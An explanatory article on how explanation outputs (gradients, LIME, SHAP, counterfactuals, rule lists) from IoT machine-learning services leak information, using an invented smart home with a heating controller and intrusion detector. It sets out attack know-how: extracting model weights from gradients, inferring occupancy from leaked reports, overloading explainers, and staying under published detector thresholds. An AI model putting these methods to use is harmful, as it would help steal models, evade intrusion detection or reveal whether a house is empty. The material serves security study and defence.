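# Security Risks of Explanation Systems in the Internet of Things

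## What is an explanation service in an Internet-of-Things system?

The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of networked sensors, appliances, vehicles and machines, together with the gateways and cloud services that process their data. Machine-learning models make many of the decisions in these systems, such as what heating level to set, when to raise an intrusion alarm and which motors to flag as about to fail. Such a model usually returns only a label or a score, without the reason for it. An explanation is additional output that supplies a reason, such as a list of the sensor readings that raised the score. The explanation service is the part of the system that computes explanations and delivers them to people or programs.

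Explanations disclose information about a model, although the literature on explainable AI mostly treats them as a benefit to the reader. In *SoK*, a review of 25 attack studies, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) point out that explanations are useful because they expose structure in the model that a label alone does not show, and that an attacker can exploit the same structure. How much the attacker gains depends on what the explanation contains and where it is sent.

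### From the sensor to the dashboard

Take a house with two automated systems. A heating controller reads the room temperature and a motion sensor and sets the boiler's output. A network intrusion detector watches the traffic of every connected device in the house, among them the thermostat, a camera and a door lock. (The house and its numbers are invented for illustration.)

Surveys describe the layout of an IoT system in layers. *Explainable AI in IoT* (2025) lists five: a sensing layer that gathers data, a network layer that connects the devices, middleware that manages them, a gateway layer that collects sensor data and sends it to the cloud, and the application layer that people use. A coarser division is more useful for security questions. *Next-Gen Explainable AI (XAI) for Federated and Distributed Internet of Things Systems* (Karras, Giannaros and colleagues, 2026) sorts published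 systems by deployment tier: the device itself, the edge (a gateway or another nearby computer) and the cloud.

The heating decision uses all three tiers. Every few minutes, the thermostat and the motion sensor send their readings to the gateway, a small computer in the house. The gateway forwards them to the manufacturer's cloud, where a model trained on records from many households computes a heating level and sends it to the boiler. When the resident opens the app and asks why the heating is on, a second program in the cloud, the explainer, uses the same readings and model to produce two numbers, +35 for the room being cold and +25 for someone being at home. The app turns these numbers into a sentence, and the cloud may also store them. An explanation report is a stored or transmitted explanation of one decision about one input record. This one indicates whether the house was occupied.

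The intrusion detector runs on a gateway near the devices. *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (Tolay, 2026) describes a design for such a gateway with two separate paths. Inside the operating-system kernel, a short program passes, drops or counts each arriving packet according to a table of current rules. Outside the kernel, ordinary software groups packets into flows and computes features of each flow, such as the connection rate, the number of distinct destinations and the gaps between packets. A model converts these features into a risk score. A controller then combines the score with the device's role and the local policy, picks a limited and reversible action such as a temporary rate limit, and writes it into the kernel's table. The action therefore affects later packets, not the one that first looked suspicious.

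Tolay's design generates the explanation alongside this process so that it does not delay an urgent response, then attaches it to the event log and the administrator's alert. In one of Tolay's sample explanations, a camera was temporarily rate-limited because its outbound connection requests had jumped, it was contacting more destinations than its baseline, and it had made repeated attempts within a short window. Another describes a thermostat connecting to unexpected outside services. Tolay argues that administrators need sentences like these and can do little with a normalised feature weight. The log entry also holds the device identifier, risk score, action taken and model version, and the operator can export it to an outside monitoring dashboard, so one alarm can leave copies of its explanation in the log, the alert and the dashboard. The framework is evidence of how engineers would arrange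 such a system, but it is a conceptual design without measurements of how well one runs.

An explainer can also run on the device. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices* (Dehghani, Thakker and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier systems that generate explanations on servers and others that do so on the device. The study compared explanation methods for a microcontroller profile with 512 kB of working memory, which limits the choice to lightweight ones, but did not test them on a physical chip.

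### What each kind of explanation returns

Explainers differ in the information they return. Oksuz and colleagues treat an explanation as a function of the trained model, the record being explained and any other resources the explainer uses, such as a reference dataset, the model's gradients or a generator of alternative records. IoT systems have borrowed most of the methods below from general research on text, images and tables.

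The **input gradient** lists, for each input feature, how fast the output would change if that feature changed slightly and the others stayed the same. If the heating model's output rises by 6 percentage points for each degree the room cools, the gradient's entry for temperature is −6 percentage points per degree. This measures sensitivity at one point, not how much the temperature contributed to tonight's setting.

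A **saliency map** displays such sensitivities for an image as a heatmap. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced a gradient-based map that highlights the areas of a given image that help distinguish a given class. A doorbell camera that reports "person" could return a map with a bright patch over the visitor's outline. Later methods such as Grad-CAM produce similar heatmaps from a network's internal activations and gradients.

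**LIME weights.** LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It fits a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single record. The explainer first describes the record as a set of components that are present or absent, such as words in a text or patches in an image. It generates many variants by switching some components off, runs the original model on every variant, and gives each variant a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original record. Then it fits a linear model to the weighted outputs, allowing only a small number of non-zero coefficients, and returns those coefficients. In symbols, LIME returns

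$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;L(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g),$$

where f is the original model, G the family of simple models, π_x the distance weighting, L the weighted error of g as an imitation of f, and Ω a penalty on complexity. The result holds only near x. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that where the original model is strongly curved even in that neighbourhood, a faithful linear explanation may not exist.

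**SHAP values.** Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took their method from cooperative game theory. The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a payout among players who produced it jointly. Here the players are the features, and the payout is the difference between the model's output for this record and its average output. Write F for the set of all features and v(S) for the model's expected output given only the features in S. The SHAP value of feature i is

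$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracketed term is what feature i adds to a group of features S that are already included. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. So the SHAP value is the feature's marginal contribution, averaged over all orderings of the features.

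With two features, the sum is short enough to calculate by hand. In this example, the heating model uses only whether the room is cold and whether someone is at home, and it sets the boiler as follows.

| | Nobody home | Someone home |
|---|---|---|
| Room warm | 0% | 20% |
| Room cold | 40% | 100% |

Assume that the four cases are equally common in the manufacturer's reference data. Tonight the room is cold and someone is home, so the output is 100. The expected outputs are:

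- with neither feature, (0 + 20 + 40 + 100) / 4 = 40;
- with only "cold", (40 + 100) / 2 = 70;
- with only "home", (20 + 100) / 2 = 60;
- with both, 100.

Two features have two orderings, so each bracket gets a weight of one half:

$$\phi_{\text{cold}}=\tfrac12(70-40)+\tfrac12(100-60)=35$$

$$\phi_{\text{home}}=\tfrac12(60-40)+\tfrac12(100-70)=25$$

These are the two numbers in the resident's app. Added to the average of 40, they give the actual output of 100. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They show that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values have this property while also giving an absent feature zero and never lowering a feature's value when a change to the model increases its contribution. LIME with its usual settings does not guarantee all three properties.

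Averaging over the orders matters because occupancy contributes 20 when it is added first and 30 when it is added second. The contributions differ because the controller heats hard only when the house is both cold and occupied.

The explanation also depends on the reference data. If someone were home in nine out of ten reference records, with everything else unchanged, the average output would be 56, and the same calculation would give 39 for cold and only 5 for home. The explanation changes even though the model and tonight's readings stay the same, because it compares those readings with what is normal in someone else's data.

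For a linear model with independent features, the formula simplifies to the feature's weight times the reading minus its average, w_i(x_i − E[x_i]). Lundberg and Lee give the model's intercept as the starting value in this case, which equals the average output if the features are centred on zero. With a weight of −6 per degree, a reading of 17 °C and an average of 20 °C, the SHAP value is +18. This value changes with the reading, while the gradient is −6 in every house.

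A **counterfactual explanation** gives a nearby input for which the model would have decided differently. For the suspicious camera, it might say that 12 destinations in that minute, instead of 60, would have raised no alarm. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this form in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* to help people understand a decision, contest it or change the next one. The reader receives an altered record, in the same units as the input, that lies on the other side of the model's decision boundary and usually close to it.

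**Global surrogate.** LIME's linear model is a local surrogate, valid around one record. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Internet of Things* (Kök, Okay and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this from a global surrogate, which imitates the whole target model. Its builder typically runs the target on a large set of records, fits a short decision tree or rule list to the outputs, and releases that as an explanation people can read without querying the target. For the intrusion detector, one rule might be "if a camera contacts more than 40 destinations a minute, raise an alert".

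Explainers also vary in how much access they need to the target model. Kök and colleagues call a method model-specific if it works for one class of models and model-agnostic if it works for any. In practice, model-specific methods usually read the model's internals, while model-agnostic methods only run the model and examine its outputs.

| Kind | What the reader receives | What the explainer needs |
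|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | One rate of change per feature | Internals of a differentiable model |
| Saliency map | A heatmap over the image | Usually internals |
| LIME weights | Coefficients of a local linear model | Outputs on many altered records |
| SHAP values | An average output and one contribution per feature | Outputs and reference data; some fast variants use internals |
| Counterfactual | An altered record with a different decision | Outputs, plus a search procedure |
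| Global surrogate | A simple model of the whole target | Outputs on many records |

The boundaries between types of explanation are not strict. Anyone who can query a model that returns numerical scores can estimate a gradient by slightly changing one input at a time. Dehghani and colleagues describe a heatmap method, RISE, that needs only repeated runs of the model on an image with random parts masked out. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP uses only a model's outputs, while their Deep SHAP uses the structure of a neural network.

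The right-hand column concerns whoever runs the explainer, normally the operator. The person who reads the result may have no access to the model. For example, a cloud service can keep every parameter secret and still return gradients computed from them. Oksuz and colleagues therefore separate what an outsider knows about a model from what its interface discloses, and criticise the common practice of calling both "black-box".

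### Why operators provide explanations

The most immediate reason to explain an alert is that it may be false. If an administrator sees that a camera's risk score rose because of a burst of connections to new addresses, they can check whether a firmware update ran at the same time and, if so, lift the camera's rate limit. Tolay lists triage, rollback decisions and later policy review among the uses of such explanations. *Explainable AI in IoT* warns that a vague explanation can seem transparent but give operators little to act on, as when a chart names "network traffic volume" as the cause of an alert without showing the packet sizes or protocols involved. Operators therefore have reason to want more detail, which an attacker would also want.

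Explanations also help to find faults in the equipment and in the model. *Explainable AI in IoT* notes that if a system stops a conveyor belt, the engineers need to know which sensor readings triggered the stop before they can repair anything. Kök and colleagues point out that IoT sensors often deliver incomplete or wrong data, and that an explanation can reveal the resulting bad decision. The clearest example of a faulty model is a text classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues examined. It separated messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed a fault that accuracy alone would have hidden: the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. An explanation should also reveal when a home detector has learned one vendor's device identifiers instead of malicious behaviour,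 though this is an inference from the text experiment.

In medicine, the explanation goes to someone responsible for the decision. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate LIME with a model that predicts flu. The explanation shows sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor can weigh this against what she knows. Jagatheesaperumal, Pham and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI over the Internet of Things (IoT)*, write that specialists need the same help when patients' activity is monitored continuously. Dehghani and colleagues, who worked with images of skin lesions, say the explanations are also for patients, and caution that a poor explanation can make people rely on a model too much.

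Companies often add explanations to home products so that residents will trust them. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a single prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it; people who have neither kind of trust will not use the system. A resident who learns that the boiler is running because the room is cold and the house is occupied may leave the controller on. The law may also require operators to explain automated decisions, and Wachter and colleagues discuss counterfactual explanations in connection with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation.

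These readers want different things. The resident needs one sentence, the administrator needs feature values, and a developer may want gradients.

### What an attacker may want

An attacker could use explanations collected from a smart home to try to obtain the model, its training data, or the readings it is currently processing, and researchers have a name for each kind of attack.

*Model extraction* means building a copy of a model, or recovering its parameters, from its responses. A competitor might extract the heating manufacturer's model, which cost money to train. An intruder might extract the network detector to test attacks on the copy without setting off alarms. Oksuz and colleagues note that, strictly speaking, extraction harms the owner's confidentiality and not any individual's privacy, but they include it because a copy can support the other two attacks.

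*Membership inference* means deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data. If a clinic trained a fall detector on its own patients, membership reveals that a person was a patient there. The same inference may seem harmless for a heating model.

*Inversion* means reconstructing a private record, or one hidden attribute of it, from a model's output or explanation. The target can be a training record or a live input, such as tonight's motion reading in the running example, which would be more useful to a burglar than any model.

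An explanation can harm someone other than the person who asked for it. Oksuz and colleagues recommend distinguishing three roles: the caller who queries the service, the data subject whom the record describes, and the adversary. In the house, the owner might query the service from the app, the readings might describe a lodger, and the adversary might be a stranger who has got hold of the owner's phone.

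Several defences against these attacks rely on *differential privacy*, a formal bound on how much a computation's output can depend on any single protected record. If the manufacturer trained the heating model twice, once with a household's record and once without it, every possible result would have to be almost equally likely in both cases, so someone who studied the result could learn very little about that record in particular. Designers achieve this by adding a carefully measured amount of random noise to the computation. A parameter, usually written ε (epsilon), sets how close the likelihoods must be. A smaller ε gives stronger protection but generally reduces accuracy. The bound covers only the records the designer chose to protect, so a bound on the training records does not cover tonight's motion reading, which enters the system after training as a live input.

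## How does an attacker get hold of an explanation in such a system?

An attacker can request an explanation from the explanation service, compute one independently, obtain a report meant for someone else, use an insider's access, or read the operator's published summary of the model. Oksuz and colleagues identified these five paths in the attack studies they reviewed, and they sort attacks by path because a defence that closes one often leaves another open. The IoT examples below are hypothetical and use the invented house with its heating controller and intrusion detector.

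### The five acquisition paths

In the **target-released** case, the attacker sends a query and the service returns the explanation for it. Suppose the heating manufacturer gives installers a programming interface that returns a heating level and its SHAP values for any set of readings. A competitor could open an installer's account, send invented temperature and motion readings, and collect the answers.

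In the **attacker-derived** case, the target returns only predictions, and the attacker builds the explanation from them by probing the target or by training a surrogate and explaining that. Anyone who can query the model can run LIME or a model-agnostic form of SHAP. In the heating example, the attacker would ask for the heating level in each combination of warm or cold room and empty or occupied house. The four answers (0, 20, 40 and 100) are enough to calculate the +35 and +25 that the app would have shown, given an assumption about how common each combination is. A wrong assumption makes the explanation less accurate. With the earlier reference data, in which someone was usually home, the service would have shown 39 and 5 instead. Even so, Oksuz and colleagues report that derived explanations have strengthened attacks on image models that provided no explanations.

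In **secondary disclosure**, someone shares, leaks, intercepts or steals an explanation that the service produced for another person. Suppose an outside company runs the monitoring dashboard and leaves its log of heating explanations on an open server. A burglar reads that occupancy contributed +25 on Monday evening and −25 on Tuesday evening. In this model, a negative number means that nobody was home, so the burglar learns that the house was empty on Tuesday evening even if the log omits the motion reading. Inferring readings takes more work when a model has many continuous inputs. In one attack that Oksuz and colleagues describe, the attacker first queries the service with their own records to learn how readings relate to explanations, then applies that relationship to the victim's explanation. The service receives only ordinary queries about the attacker's own data.

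An attacker with privileged access can use quantities that normally only the model's developers or owner can compute. One example is self-influence, which measures how strongly a training record affects the model's result on that same record. A contractor's account on the manufacturer's cloud, meant for diagnosing faulty boilers, might also give access to the training data and debugging tools. Anyone who stole its password could then compute self-influence scores.

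Oksuz and colleagues leave out of their collection leaks from the gradients that computers exchange in distributed training. These gradients can reveal the training data, but they are training messages, not explanations. IoT operators still have to consider the two kinds of leak together, because many use federated learning, in which devices train on their own data and send only model updates to a server. *Intelligent defense at the edge* (Kumar and Jerlin, 2026), a survey of intrusion detection for connected devices, lists gradient leakage among the risks at the gateway level.

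An attacker can read a **released global artifact**, a simplified version of the whole model that the operator publishes. For example, a detector's vendor might print its rule list in a manual for administrators, including the rule that a camera contacting more than 40 destinations a minute raises an alert. An intruder who has read the manual would keep a hijacked camera at 39. The rules only approximate the detector, so 39 might still set off an alarm, but the intruder has a starting point without querying the detector. The vendor cannot recall the copies, and query limits don't stop an intruder from reading them.

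The evidence is very uneven across these paths. According to the coding in Oksuz and colleagues' tables, 21 of the 25 studies rely at least partly on explanations that the target released. Four use attacker-derived explanations, and three use secondary disclosure, the burglar's path, which may matter most to a household. Privileged access and released artifacts have one study each. Some studies use more than one path.

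### What "black-box" leaves out

Researchers commonly call an attack white-box if the attacker knows the model's parameters and black-box if the attacker can only query the model. Oksuz and colleagues object that papers have used "black-box" for services that return only a label, a label and a counterfactual, or the full input gradient. They therefore distinguish *model knowledge* (of the parameters, architecture or training data) from *interface disclosure*.

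A gradient explanation can reveal far more about a model than a label does. The gradient of a linear model is its list of weights. If the heating model were linear with 20 inputs, one gradient response would contain all 20 weights, whereas one on-or-off label carries at most one bit. In both cases, the manufacturer could truthfully say that it had never released the parameters.

To make attacks comparable, Oksuz and colleagues describe each setting by six components:

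$$\mathcal{T}=\langle G,\;K_M,\;O,\;A_E,\;K_D,\;Q\rangle$$

G is the attacker's goal and the asset under attack, K_M is what the attacker knows about the model, and O is the prediction output. A_E is how the attacker acquires explanations, K_D is any additional data and knowledge, and Q is the number of queries and whether the attacker can adapt them to earlier answers. The table lists these components for two of the attackers above, both of which would count as black-box under the usual terminology.

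| Component | Competitor with an installer's account | Burglar with a leaked log |
|---|---|---|
| Goal and asset | A copy of the heating model | Whether one house is empty |
| Model knowledge | No parameters | No parameters |
| Prediction output | Exact heating level | Whatever the log recorded |
| Explanation acquisition | Target-released | Secondary disclosure |
| Additional data | Typical household readings | Explanations from the burglar's own thermostat |
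| Queries | Thousands, each chosen after the last answer | None about the victim |

Rationing requests would slow the competitor down but would not affect what the burglar can read in the log.

An attack description also has to identify the caller, the data subject and the adversary separately. When the target releases the explanation, the adversary is often the caller, and the record may describe the adversary or no one. In secondary disclosure, the adversary may call the service about one record to reconstruct another person's record.

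These roles are easy to confuse with household sensors, because a motion sensor records everyone in the room, while the account belongs to one person. A landlord who holds the thermostat account can open the app and see whether the tenant was home last night. The landlord is then both caller and adversary, and the tenant is the data subject. Even a working login check doesn't prevent this, because it verifies who is calling, not whom the readings describe. On the gateway, there may be no human caller, because the software explains every alarm automatically.

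### How much the explanation itself adds

When an attack on a model with explanations succeeds, the explanations may have had little to do with it. The proper comparison is with the same attacker working without them. Oksuz and colleagues write this difference, the marginal leakage, as

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{XAI}}=M(A\mid o,e,K,Q)-M(A\mid o,K,Q).$$

M measures the success of attack A, o is the prediction, e is the explanation, K is what the attacker knows beforehand, and Q is the query budget. The two terms differ only in e. For measures where a lower value means a better attack, such as reconstruction error, the sign is reversed.

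Suppose an attacker knows the heating model's table of outputs and wants to tell whether someone is home. Let M be the share of correct guesses, and assume the four input combinations are equally common. If the service discloses the exact heating level, the attacker can work out the combination from that alone, because each of the four levels belongs to only one combination. M is then 100% with or without the explanation, so the marginal leakage is zero.

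Now suppose the service discloses only whether the boiler is on. The boiler is on in three of the four combinations, and someone is home in two of those three. The attacker's best rule is to guess "home" when the boiler is on and "empty" when it is off, which is right 75% of the time. Adding the explanation raises this to 100%, because the sign of the occupancy number shows whether someone is home. The marginal leakage is 25 percentage points, although the explanation is the same in both versions of the service.

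Few published studies isolate how much explanations add to an attack's success. According to Oksuz and colleagues, many studies change the optimiser, the query strategy or the architecture of the copied model at the same time as they add explanations. They cite a membership-inference study whose control experiment, run without explanations, also did considerably better than older attacks, so the explanations account for only part of the gain. One study of model extraction makes a cleaner comparison by training the copy once on predictions alone and once on predictions plus explanations, within the same set-up.

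A comparison of attackers with and without explanations depends on what counts as a query. Oksuz and colleagues point out that one request for a SHAP or LIME explanation can trigger many runs of the model inside the service. Suppose it triggers 100. If the attacker without explanations gets one query for each explanation request, the measured benefit of the explanation includes the benefit of all 100 runs. If that attacker gets 100 queries instead, and the service returns scores, the attacker could fit a LIME-style linear model to the answers, and much of the apparent gain might disappear. An operator who limits requests needs the comparison per request, while the comparison per model run shows whether the explanation disclosed anything that the predictions would not have.

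### What the surveys claimed and what researchers measured

Surveys of connected devices were warning about explanations by 2022. *A Survey on XAI for Beyond 5G Security* (Senevirathna, La and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest argument, covering the mobile networks planned to follow 5G and the devices attached to them. It argues that attacks on machine-learning models work better the more the attacker knows about how the model decides, so hiding the decision process is a defence that explanations remove. The survey applies this argument to membership inference, model extraction, *poisoning* (corrupting a model through its training data) and *evasion* (altering an input so that the model misclassifies it).

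Senevirathna and colleagues describe how an attacker could use explanations to evade detection. The explanation lists the features that mattered most to the prediction, so the attacker knows which ones to alter. The attacker changes them a little, reads the new prediction and explanation, and repeats until the detector lets the malicious traffic through. This account is plausible, but they base it on other people's work and did not measure it on a network.

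They also raise an objection to their own argument, which is that some membership-inference attacks work as well against a black-box model as against a white-box one. For those attacks, an explanation would add no vulnerability, so the marginal leakage in the formula above would be zero. But the objection applies only to those attacks, and it doesn't show that a service can safely return gradients to someone trying to copy the model.

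Two other surveys from 2022 cover this in less detail. Kök and colleagues write that attackers could use explanations to find small input changes that change the output, citing a general review from 2020. Jagatheesaperumal and colleagues write that researchers still need to explore defences for explanation systems and extend threat models to real-world settings. Neither passage reports an experiment on connected devices.

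In *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025) reviewed 57 studies selected from 1,943 published between 2019 and 2024. They report demonstrated attacks that identified members of the training set, copied models, inferred sensitive attributes and reconstructed training data, including attacks on explanation methods that commercial systems use. They also describe a leak that requires no attack. Some explainers justify a decision by showing a similar case, which reveals someone's record if the case comes from the training set.

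These experiments support the general warning with measurements, but mostly outside the IoT. Oksuz and colleagues note that most of the evidence comes from tabular data and images, with much less from sequential data, which most sensors produce. They list only one of the 25 studies as using sensor data, and that study used recordings of the brain's electrical activity.

There is good evidence that explanations can help an attacker, but the claim that they help more in an IoT system is an inference from how such systems work. The IoT surveys of 2026 do not supply the missing evidence. Karras and colleagues found that only a minority of the studies they reviewed quantified the trade-off between privacy and usefulness. Kumar and Jerlin include explanations in their proposed framework to make detection transparent. *AI-driven cybersecurity for industrial internet of things* (Singhal and Kumar,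 2026), a review of 150 studies, lists the lack of explainability as one reason industrial detectors that score well on test data are hard to use in practice.

### Computing cost, offloading and overload

Part of that inference starts from how much computation an explanation takes. Allana and colleagues note that explainers such as LIME and SHAP, which rerun the model on altered inputs, are slower than gradient-based methods, and that the time grows with the number of features. The growth is steep for exact SHAP values because the formula needs the model's expected output for every possible group of features: 4 groups for two features, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty. Practical explainers therefore sample the groups, and the number of samples largely determines the amount of computation.

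The table assumes that a gateway can run its model 1,000 times a second and that one explanation takes 10 or 100 runs. The run counts per explanation are assumptions, not measurements. The table also includes an exact calculation for ten features, with only one run per group, and the case where the gateway already uses 800 runs a second for its normal decisions.

| Model runs per explanation | Gateway otherwise idle | Gateway with 200 spare runs a second |
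|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 explanations a second | 20 a second |
| 100 | 10 a second | 2 a second |
| 1,024 | About 1 a second | About 1 every 5 seconds |

Delay matters as well as throughput. If the gateway runs the model one input at a time, each run takes a millisecond and a 100-run explanation takes a tenth of a second. Karras and colleagues say that some IoT decisions, such as those that prevent cascading failures in a power grid or collisions between vehicles, must arrive sooner than that, so the explanation would have to come after the decision. They also found that researchers often put explainers that need a lot of computation on constrained hardware without accounting for delay, memory or energy.

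The obvious remedy is to compute explanations outside the device. Senevirathna and colleagues observe that wearable sensors already struggle to find enough computing power to run strong encryption alongside their models. They suggest that explaining a decision afterwards in the cloud moves the resulting vulnerability there, to what they consider a more trusted environment. Kumar and Jerlin likewise place explanation analytics in the cloud layer of their architecture.

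How much exposure explaining in the cloud adds depends on what data the house already sends out. The heating controller sends its readings to the cloud anyway, so explaining there adds only the transmission of the report back to the house and any copy that the cloud keeps. The intrusion detector runs on the gateway, so explaining its alarms in the cloud would send out traffic features that would otherwise stay in the house. The explainer also has to rerun the detector, so the vendor must either keep a second copy of the model in the cloud or let the cloud query the gateway many times for each explanation. Either choice gives an intruder another place to look for the report, the readings or the model.

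The same arithmetic applies to deliberate overload. An attacker sending ordinary prediction requests would need 1,000 a second to use up all 1,000 runs a second. If each explanation takes 100 runs, 10 explanation requests a second would be enough, and on the busy gateway a little over 2 a second would exceed the spare capacity. A handful of compromised devices could send that many without standing out by volume.

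The attacker may not need permission to ask for explanations. If the gateway automatically explains every alarm, anyone who can generate suspicious traffic can make it produce explanations. Tolay's design would limit the damage, but only if the explainer could not take processor time from the detector. It generates explanations alongside the response rather than before it, so blocking could continue while explanations queued up. Even then, the administrator would receive alerts without explanations during an attack.

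This overload comes from a calculation, not a reported attack. Oksuz and colleagues discuss the hidden model runs only as a problem for comparing studies. Senevirathna and colleagues do not mention overloading the explainer in their account of the new security problems that explanations bring. Someone may still have attempted it, and a test on a real gateway would be simple to run.

### Physical access, long lifetimes and identical models

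Attackers can also reach the devices physically. Kumar and Jerlin note that operators often install them in scattered places where nobody can watch them, and that many run old firmware with weak authentication. Someone who opens an unattended gateway may find stored explanation reports, which is secondary disclosure, or a working maintenance port, which gives privileged access. An attacker can also query a device by changing its surroundings, for example by warming the thermostat by hand and watching the boiler. This collects predictions slowly but leaves no trace of an unusual account.

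Physical access can also make explanations less useful to an attacker. If an intruder copies the complete model from the gateway's memory, its explanations are almost no further help in stealing the model. Reports about other households remain useful because the model does not contain their current readings. The effect of physical access therefore depends on whether the model runs on the device or in the cloud.

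A device that stays in service for years gives an attacker time to collect explanations. Even a limit of 100 explanations a day allows 182,500 over five years. A published rule list also stays useful until the vendor changes the underlying model. Regular model updates would force the attacker to repeat some of the work. The old firmware on many devices suggests that they do not receive such updates, although a model that runs in the cloud can change without any update to the device.

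Manufacturers may also install the same model in every unit of a product. An attacker can then buy one thermostat, study it at home for as long as necessary and apply the results to every other house with the same product. This especially helps the two-step attack on leaked reports, because the attacker's own unit supplies the examples needed to interpret a stranger's explanation. Several units with separate accounts would also let the attacker spread queries across them so that no account looked unusually busy.

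How well the results carry over depends on how alike the installations are. SHAP values depend on the reference data, so if a manufacturer used each household's own history as that data, one buyer's thermostat would be a poorer guide to another's. A model that kept learning separately in each house would have a similar effect. Measuring how well the results transfer would require explanations from many units of the same product. So far, the claim that they transfer easily across a fleet is based only on reasoning about how the attack works.

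## Can explanations be used to copy the model?

Explanations can be used to copy a model. One explanation can be enough for the simplest models, while for larger ones explanations mainly reduce the number of requests an attacker has to send. This attack, called model extraction, is the most studied of the three and appears in 13 of the 25 studies that Oksuz and colleagues reviewed. Those 13 studies used image, tabular and graph data. The review's tables list none that used data from connected devices, and the closest match used cybersecurity data.

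### What counts as a copy

Researchers usually judge a copy by its fidelity, the share of inputs on which it agrees with the original. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, write this as

$$\mathrm{Fid}(S)=\frac{1}{|X_r|}\sum_{x\in X_r}\mathbb{I}\bigl(S(x)=B(x)\bigr),$$

where B is the original, S is the copy and X_r is a reference set of inputs. The term in the sum is 1 when the two models agree and 0 when they don't. Accuracy, by contrast, is the share of inputs on which the copy gives the true answer. If a detector overlooks a certain kind of intrusion, a faithful copy overlooks it too, while an accurate copy might catch it.

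Aïvodji and colleagues distinguish theft, where the attacker wants a substitute for a paid service and needs accuracy, from reconnaissance, where the attacker wants to study the original and needs fidelity. An attacker with a faithful copy can use it to search for inputs that the original misclassifies, which leaves no entries in the original's log.

A fidelity figure is hard to interpret without knowing which inputs were used to measure it. Suppose a detector raises an alarm on 1% of ordinary traffic. A copy that never raises an alarm has 99% fidelity on that traffic but gives an intruder no information. Some researchers therefore also test copies on inputs drawn evenly from the whole range of possible values. A copy that agrees with the original on every possible input is functionally equivalent to it, even if its internal structure is different.

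Fidelity must also be considered with the number of requests, since explanations often help an attacker mainly by reducing the requests needed. Oksuz and colleagues recommend plotting fidelity against requests, because a single final score can fail to show whether the explanations saved ten requests or several million.

### What a gradient gives the copier

The gradient of a linear model, f(x) = w·x + c, is its list of weights w, so one gradient explanation gives the attacker everything except the constant c. The attacker can then find c by subtracting w·x from the model's prediction for the same input.

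Logistic regression, which turns a linear model's output into a probability, needs one more step. Its gradient is

$$\nabla f(x)=f(x)\,\bigl(1-f(x)\bigr)\,w,$$

so the attacker divides the gradient by f(x)(1 − f(x)). If the service returns a score of 0.8 and the gradient (0.48, 0.64), the divisor is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and the weights are 3 and 4.

SHAP values can disclose the same weights in two requests if the features are independent. In the linear version of the heating model, temperature had a SHAP value of +18 at 17 °C, and at 19 °C the value would be +6. The value falls by 12 when the temperature rises by 2 °C, so the weight is −6 per degree.

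*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) extended the gradient attack to neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs zero when its weighted input is negative and outputs that input unchanged when it is positive. The network is therefore piecewise linear. Within each piece, the same units are active and the gradient is the sum of their contributions.

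Crossing from one piece to the next switches a unit on or off. If the gradient is (2, 1) on one side and (1, 4) on the other, the difference (−1, 3) is that unit's contribution, possibly with the sign reversed. The attacker finds these crossings by picking a random line through the input space and repeatedly halving an interval on it until two nearby points with different gradients enclose a single crossing. After finding every unit, the attacker uses two more predictions per unit to determine the signs.

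This takes on the order of h log h requests for h hidden units, regardless of the number of inputs. Without gradients, the number of requests is multiplied by roughly the number of inputs. The proof requires the units' weight vectors to be linearly independent, which rules out networks with more hidden units than inputs.

For more complicated networks, Milli and colleagues had no such proof and used ordinary training. They trained one copy to match the original's predictions and another to match its gradients as well, using images from outside the original's training data. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the copy of a small convolutional network reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient requests, compared with 1,000 requests for predictions alone. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the same type of network took 100 gradient requests instead of 10,000. For two deeper networks,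 VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of requests only tenfold. They helped very little when the attacker used a ResNet-18 to copy a VGG11.

The attacker could copy the digit model without realistic images. With random noise as input, 10 gradient requests produced a copy with 84% accuracy, while 10,000 prediction requests produced one with 71%.

Explanations reduced the number of requests to 10 because each response carried so much information, so the figure is less dramatic than it looks. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so 10 gradients contain 7,840 numbers. Estimating those gradients by changing one pixel at a time would take 785 predictions for each, or 7,850 in total, far more than the 1,000 predictions that were enough without gradients. With LIME and model-agnostic SHAP, each explanation also requires many model runs, which a count of requests leaves out.

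Attackers who have no suitable images can use *data-free extraction*, in which a second network generates the inputs. To train this generator, they need to know how the original model's output changes with its input, and estimating this from predictions takes many requests. According to Oksuz and colleagues, an attack called MEGEX gets this information directly from gradient explanations. On CIFAR-10, its copy reached 81.13% accuracy with 2.5 million requests, while a comparable attack without explanations needed 20 million. With 20 million requests, MEGEX reached 91.61%. A household service that gave 100 explanations a day would take about 68 years to answer 2.5 million requests.

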